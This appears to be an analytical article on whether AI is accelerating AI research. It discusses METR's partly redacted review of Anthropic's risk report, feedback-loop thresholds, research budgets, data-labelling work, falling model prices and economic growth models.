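Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and the public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It includes the index results, METR's conclusions and a table describing important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Disclosing the evidence might therefore not have settled the question, but without seeing it, readers cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

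McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

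METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its account is therefore better evidence than an announcement from Anthropic alone, but weaker evidence than data that several groups could analyse.

### Anthropic's own, lower estimates

Until November, Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. According to its August risk report, AI was speeding up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the central estimate in the private version, which METR also read, was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

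KSL quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The dispute is mainly about presentation, since the data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily think the factor was only 1.3.

In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Much of the apparent conflict with METR's result comes from definitions. METR's doubling includes acceleration from all causes, so if AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, AI's own effect is less than twofold. Anthropic's test is also stricter because "sustained" excludes a one-off jump, which evidence from released models alone could not rule out. METR's data run to the end of October, so they include Model 4 and other results that did not exist when Anthropic made its assessment.

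The factor of 2 attracts attention because Anthropic's safety policy depends on how much AI accelerates its research. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's argument about an earlier model for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Zvi quotes, saying that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed already.

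### The case for doubt

Several people had examined similar evidence earlier and seen much less of a speed-up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at benchmarks, company revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute. He warned that a striking result on agentic tasks was a single data point, and that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain it. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

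Whether a model appears to be ahead of the trend can depend on the analysis. Todd writes that outsiders judged Claude Mythos Preview to be on trend on the public ECI, while on Anthropic's version it seemed to represent about six months of progress in just over two. A reader replied that both comparisons used the same scores from Anthropic. If so, the results differed because people drew the trend differently, not because they used different tests.

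Estimates of staff productivity also pointed to a small effect. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the announcement of Mythos, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic a little later. Even if every part of a researcher's work had sped up that much, overall progress would have been only 7 to 12 per cent faster, depending on whether labour has a weight of one third or 0.55. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

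METR's assessment resolves some of these doubts. It covers several models instead of one and, at least for Anthropic, rules out the surge in training compute that worried Todd. The productivity estimates may still have been right when people made them, because AI's contribution seems to have grown during the year.

Naam's objection to benchmarks applies to the index too, and in September he read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and says its figure may be too high partly because the index focuses on checkable work. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic's models are getting better at gradable tasks twice as fast as before but becoming useful for open-ended research at a steadier rate. But METR also saw evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so a better measure might not lower the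 estimate.

The best reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry is that the public frontier has advanced steadily. If Anthropic's rate nearly doubled while the frontier kept rising by about 14 points a year, Anthropic either was catching up or has unreleased models well ahead of anything the public can use. Similar access to OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help decide between these explanations. The most useful disclosure would be each model's score and the date staff could first use it.

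### Comparing the result with the feedback threshold

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress sustains its own acceleration only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. A doubled pace does not by itself show that this is happening. The comparison below is not a METR finding. It is arithmetic on published figures and treats Anthropic's index as equivalent to the ECI.

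METR's central estimate implied that AI had raised research effort 2.9-fold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's newest internal models presumably score higher. If the whole rise came after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, research effort rose by an average of at most 7 per cent per point, about half of what the threshold requires.

The result is even clearer in OpenAI's public scores, where GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5. At 15 per cent more research effort per point, better models would have had to raise OpenAI's effort about elevenfold. Its researchers said how much staff and compute they would give up to keep their agents, and their answers imply a rise of only about 1.2-fold.

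A feedback loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose that every year hiring and chip purchases triple research effort and training compute grows 4.5-fold, and that the returns to research are 1. If each ECI point adds 7 per cent to effort, overall progress eventually becomes about 1.8 times as fast and stays at that pace. This is close to METR's estimate of AI's effect, so a runaway loop is not needed to explain that estimate.

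The margin is uncertain, however. If the whole 2.9-fold gain had come with the most recent seven points, each would have added about 16 per cent, just above the threshold. METR thinks AI became the main cause only in 2026, which makes such a recent rise more plausible than an even spread over 16 points. The highest estimates of the returns to research also lower the threshold to 7 or 8 per cent, about the same as the average gain per point.

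METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its current view. Zvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, which outsiders would need most to judge whether the loop is likely to strengthen or fade.

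## Effects on budgets, jobs, prices and economic growth

If an agent does more research per dollar than another hire or another batch of experiments, a laboratory should move money towards running agents. OpenAI's figures suggest that this shift has begun. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for a family of models, reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, while token use by the company's agents grew about 22-fold. OpenAI also found that the median member of its research department used its Codex agent 56 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025.

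### From wages to inference compute

The 100-fold increase is in the agents' share of compute, so it is evidence that chips moved to agents from other research uses, not that money moved out of wages. Suppose a laboratory spends $33 million on staff and $67 million on research compute, and coding inference rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent of that compute. Spending on the agents rises from less than $0.1 million to $6.7 million. Wages stay at 33 per cent of the budget if the laboratory takes the chips from experiments, fall to about 31 per cent if it adds new money for the agents, and fall to about 26 per cent if it pays for them by hiring fewer people.

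Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. In August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using agents at a rate of more than $150,000 a year at list prices, and by the company's November update the rate had quadrupled. The November rate would cover the salary of another well-paid employee, so managers now have a real choice between hiring and using more agents.

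The split of the research budget is also evidence about acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is worth about as much to a laboratory as 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. If the laboratory spends its money efficiently, research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by inference's share of the budget. In the example, inference takes 6.7 per cent of the budget, so each point adds only 1 to 2 per cent to research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration would need 15 per cent a point, which would require inference to take at least half of the budget.

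That calculation depends on a 2023 estimate of how inference trades off against training, and Cunningham and colleagues consider that estimate out of date. No laboratory publishes what share of its research spending goes to inference, which is the larger gap. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that governments consider making companies report how they divide research money between people, experiments and AI labour.

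### Do firms with more compute pull ahead?

A company can rent or install chips faster than it can find and train good researchers, so agents may help the companies that already have the most compute. If two laboratories have equal staff but one has ten times the compute, that one has 4.6 times the research effort, assuming a weight of one third on labour and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. The ratio would rise to 6.8 if agents running on the laboratories' own chips took over half of labour's weight, and to 10 if they took over all of it.

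OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, during a rapid acceleration, a small difference in technical skill between companies could lead to a large difference in their models' capabilities.

Cheaper models let small laboratories use AI research assistants without paying flagship prices. OpenAI scored its July models on an internal set of AI research tasks, such as debugging, speeding up kernels and improving another model. The flagship, Sol, scored 57.9. Terra, at half Sol's price per token, scored 56.3. Luna, at a fifth of Sol's price, scored 41.9, about the same as the previous flagship, GPT-5.5. A small laboratory could therefore match the previous flagship's performance on these tasks for a fifth of the new one's price per token, but it could not rent models that OpenAI had not yet released.

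Open models, which anyone can download, narrow the gap further by limiting how far a leader can pull ahead in software. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were on average about three months behind the frontier on the ECI. At 14 points a year, three months is 3.5 points. If the frontier moved twice as fast and the lag stayed at three months, the gap would double to 7 points. The estimate is a year old and compares only released models. A company that downloads an open model also still needs chips to run it, so open models do little to reduce a leader's advantage in hardware.

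### Data work moves to experts

AI labelling first reduced the value of general annotation, which was already badly paid in some countries. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama took home less than $2 an hour. That year, Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled text at about a thirtieth of the cost of crowd workers.

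At those rates, a million labels cost roughly $90,000 from crowd workers and $3,000 from the model. The savings would pay for about 1,000 hours of expert work at $85 an hour, roughly the average that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI, said it was paying in October 2025. A laboratory can therefore spend as much on human data as before while employing far fewer people and hiring for different skills.

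xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this change openly. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, according to *Business Insider*. Scale AI's layoffs are harder to interpret. The company cut about 200 employees, 14 per cent of its staff, in July 2025, but only weeks after Meta had bought nearly half of it and some of its large customers had started to leave. Losing customers to rivals would have cost those jobs even if no AI system had ever labelled anything.

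Suppliers' revenue suggests that total demand for human data kept growing. In August 2025, well after AI labelling had become cheap, Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI were each earning around $1 billion a year in revenue. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using such figures to estimate what laboratories spend on data. Revenue is a poor guide to workers' incomes, though, because it includes the supplier's margin. The gap between $2 and $85 an hour doesn't show that anyone's pay rose either, since the two groups of workers live in different countries and do different jobs.

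Expert work may become easier to automate. Cunningham and colleagues expect a one-off gain from better filtering of web text, whereas laboratories could keep producing more post-training data, with AI helping to design the training environments. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for models that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, experts need only invent a problem and write a test that the model cannot pass without solving it. Demand for experts will probably last longer in fields such as medicine, where a person still has to judge the answer.

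### The falling price of a fixed capability

Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were also the most recent, so they had been measured over the shortest time.

These estimates track the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches the score, but what users pay for a task also depends on how many tokens it takes. OpenAI reports that Luna scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on an independent index of coding agents, with about half as many output tokens and at about a quarter of the estimated cost. The estimated saving was therefore about twofold per output token and fourfold per task.

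The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Sol beat Claude Fable 5 on the same index with less than half the output tokens, but it cost only about a third less, so each output token cost at least a third more. Sol's most powerful setting runs four agents at once. If each agent uses as many tokens as one agent would alone, the task costs four times as much at the same token price.

Per-task cost figures are less stable than price lists because they depend on an estimate of how many tokens a typical task uses. The launch post put Sol's cost a third below Fable 5's. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) put it at less than half of Fable 5's in the same comparison.

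The July engineering post is also the best available evidence on how much AI tools contribute to falling prices. OpenAI says that Sol rewrote the kernels that run its models, and that this and related work cut the total cost of serving them by 20 per cent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that guesses the next few tokens for the main model to check. These experiments made text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient.

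If both savings apply to the whole bill and do not overlap, they reduce it by about 30 per cent. At Epoch AI's median rate, prices fall that much in about five weeks. OpenAI also says Sol helped to spread requests better across its machines, which "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no number. But its engineers would have found some of the improvements without AI. Most of the yearly fall must come from elsewhere, including smaller models that match older large ones, better chips and competition between sellers. AI-written training data probably helped the smaller models, but nobody has measured its contribution separately.

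### What AI could add to growth through research

Cheaper and better AI can also speed up research in other fields. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how much American productivity growth would rise if all research came to rely on computing as heavily as computer vision does. They argue that the number of researchers grows only as fast as the workforce, but a growing economy can keep buying more computers. If research depends more on computers, the additional machines produce more ideas, which raise growth again.

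In their model, the economy produces new ideas at the rate

new ideas per year = B · K^c · L^w · I^θ

where K is the capital used in research, L is the number of researchers, I is the stock of existing ideas and B is a constant. The exponents c and w measure how much capital and researchers matter, and θ measures how far old ideas help to produce new ones. In the long run, if the workforce grows at a rate n, ideas grow at the rate

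n · (c + w) / (1 − c − θ)

The exponent c appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a rise in the importance of capital has a double effect. Besiroglu and colleagues took w = 0.4 and θ = 0.5 from earlier research. To find out how much computing matters compared with people, they analysed 136 image-recognition results from papers published between 2012 and 2021. They had compute figures for each result, and estimated each research team's strength with a neural network trained to predict the citations and journal rank of 49,251 papers.

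Using 1 per cent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more human skill with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. On these estimates, a laboratory that spends efficiently would put 34 to 37 per cent of its budget into computing, whereas equipment and software usually take 3 to 20 per cent in American science and engineering. The table applies the long-run formula and assumes the workforce grows 1 per cent a year, which reproduces the published results.

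| Capital's share of research spending | Long-run productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 34% (vision research, lower estimate) | 2.1% |
| 37% (vision research, higher estimate) | 2.4% |
| 44% (object detection alone) | 3.9% |

Besiroglu and colleagues prefer the range of 2.1 to 2.4 per cent, compared with an American average of 1.2 per cent between 1948 and 2021. Any single figure is fragile. Between the last two rows, a rise of seven percentage points in the capital share adds 1.5 points of growth. The estimates also depend on θ. If old ideas gave no help in finding new ones (θ = 0), raising the share from 10 to 34 per cent would increase growth only from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent.

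The assumption that every field can follow computer vision is more doubtful than the arithmetic. A vision researcher learns within days whether a model recognises more images, but a drug researcher has to wait for patients to respond, and faster computers do not shorten that wait. The estimate is also for a long-run rate and does not include how many years the economy would need to reach it. It is best read as the effect of a complete change in how people do research, which is far more than the coding assistants and labelling tools used in AI laboratories could produce alone.

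### Feedback between research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues treat research as a single activity. Better software makes chip research more productive, better chips speed up software research, and progress in either raises economic output, which pays for more research in both. Ideas also become harder to find in every sector. If the combined feedback outweighs this growing difficulty, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

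Feedback between sectors can accelerate progress even when each sector's own feedback is too weak to do so. In a hypothetical example, a 1 per cent advance in software raises the output of software research by 0.6 per cent and that of chip research by 0.5 per cent, while a 1 per cent advance in chips raises the output of chip research by 0.6 per cent and that of software research by 0.5 per cent. Progress in either sector alone would slow down, because 0.6 is below 1. When both advance by 1 per cent together, each sector's research output rises by 1.1 per cent, and progress accelerates. In larger networks, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of such effects, which measures how much the whole network amplifies an advance, exceeds 1.

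In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its output becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy can do that, so the result is better understood as a period of extremely fast growth whose end the model cannot describe. Tasks that resist automation do not prevent a singularity in the model, provided that automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

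Both conditions are hard to meet. Fully automating software research would go well beyond what a narrow tool does, and Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back progress. Epoch AI also objects that limits on running research in parallel could delay a singularity. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the experiments have to run in order, however many agents are available.

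### Feedback through revenue

A weaker version of the economic loop is already running inside AI companies. A better model earns more revenue, which the company spends on chips to train a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is happening, and note that it can happen without AI visibly affecting national output. The loop can make models more capable even if the company's algorithms do not improve.

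For this loop to sustain an acceleration by itself, each extra ECI point would have to raise revenue by about 15 per cent, given their estimate of how capability responds to training compute. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better models caused all of that growth, and ECI scores rose by 14 points a year, each point would raise revenue by about 8 per cent.

That is too little to sustain acceleration alone, but the effects of the loops add together. Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the loops' combined strength, so the next table applies their formula to published figures. The calculation assumes that each ECI point raises research effort by 3 per cent, that compute has a weight of two thirds in research, that the returns to research are 1, and that companies spend extra revenue on chips at constant prices. A total above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

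| Feedback loop | Strength if better models explain all revenue growth | Strength if they explain half |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves algorithms directly | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.04 | 0.62 |

The first total is large, but it uses the most generous assumption about revenue. Revenue also grows because more people hear about the products and companies hire more sales staff. On these figures, money contributes more to the feedback than AI's direct help with research does.

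Revenue is also an imperfect guide to spending, because laboratories pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets depend on what investors expect the next model to earn. More money does not always lead to more compute, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. These loops are slower than the one through algorithms, since a company can use better code the same day but needs years to build a data centre.

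### Narrow and broad capabilities

The models above assume that an AI system good at improving algorithms is also good at other valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues separate these abilities. In their model, better algorithms raise both *narrow capabilities*, which help to find further algorithmic improvements, and *broad capabilities*, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so this feedback loop can speed up regardless of what happens to broad capabilities.

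Algorithmic efficiency could improve at an accelerating rate while AI's usefulness to the wider economy grows at a steady one. In a hypothetical case, efficiency doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three. The first doubling makes AI 10 per cent more useful to the wider economy, the second 5 per cent and the third 2.5 per cent, because each adds less in areas where good training data are scarce. Usefulness therefore grows by only about 10 per cent a year throughout.

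The main reason to expect such a split is that results are easier to check in some fields than in others. No program can determine within minutes whether a sales strategy or a treatment plan was right. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration would first affect software, mathematics and games, and that progress would be slower in messier fields. Software, mathematics and games are also part of the economy, so a narrow acceleration would still have some effect on output.

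Progress in one area could also spread to another. If a narrow system used to raise a benchmark score found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, the shortage of data elsewhere would matter less. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible, but their model does not predict how likely it is.

### What executives report

Surveys of firms show that AI has had little effect on the wider economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these figures imply about 0.6 per cent fewer jobs.

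The survey is good evidence against a large effect that most firms had already noticed, but much weaker evidence against a small one. If AI speeds up a twentieth of a firm's work by 20 per cent, the firm's productivity rises by 0.8 per cent, which an executive could easily miss among changes in prices, orders and staff. The three years also include a long period before capable agents existed. Benefits to consumers do not appear in a firm's accounts, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than they earn for the companies that sell them.

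The survey answers provide almost no evidence about the speed of AI research, since very few of the firms build frontier models. Most companies would see little change if AI tools sped up progress only inside a few laboratories, but also if the tools were less useful than their makers claim, or if firms needed several more years to reorganise around them. Yotzov and colleagues could begin to separate these explanations by surveying the same firms again and linking the answers to records of which tasks the firms' staff do with AI.
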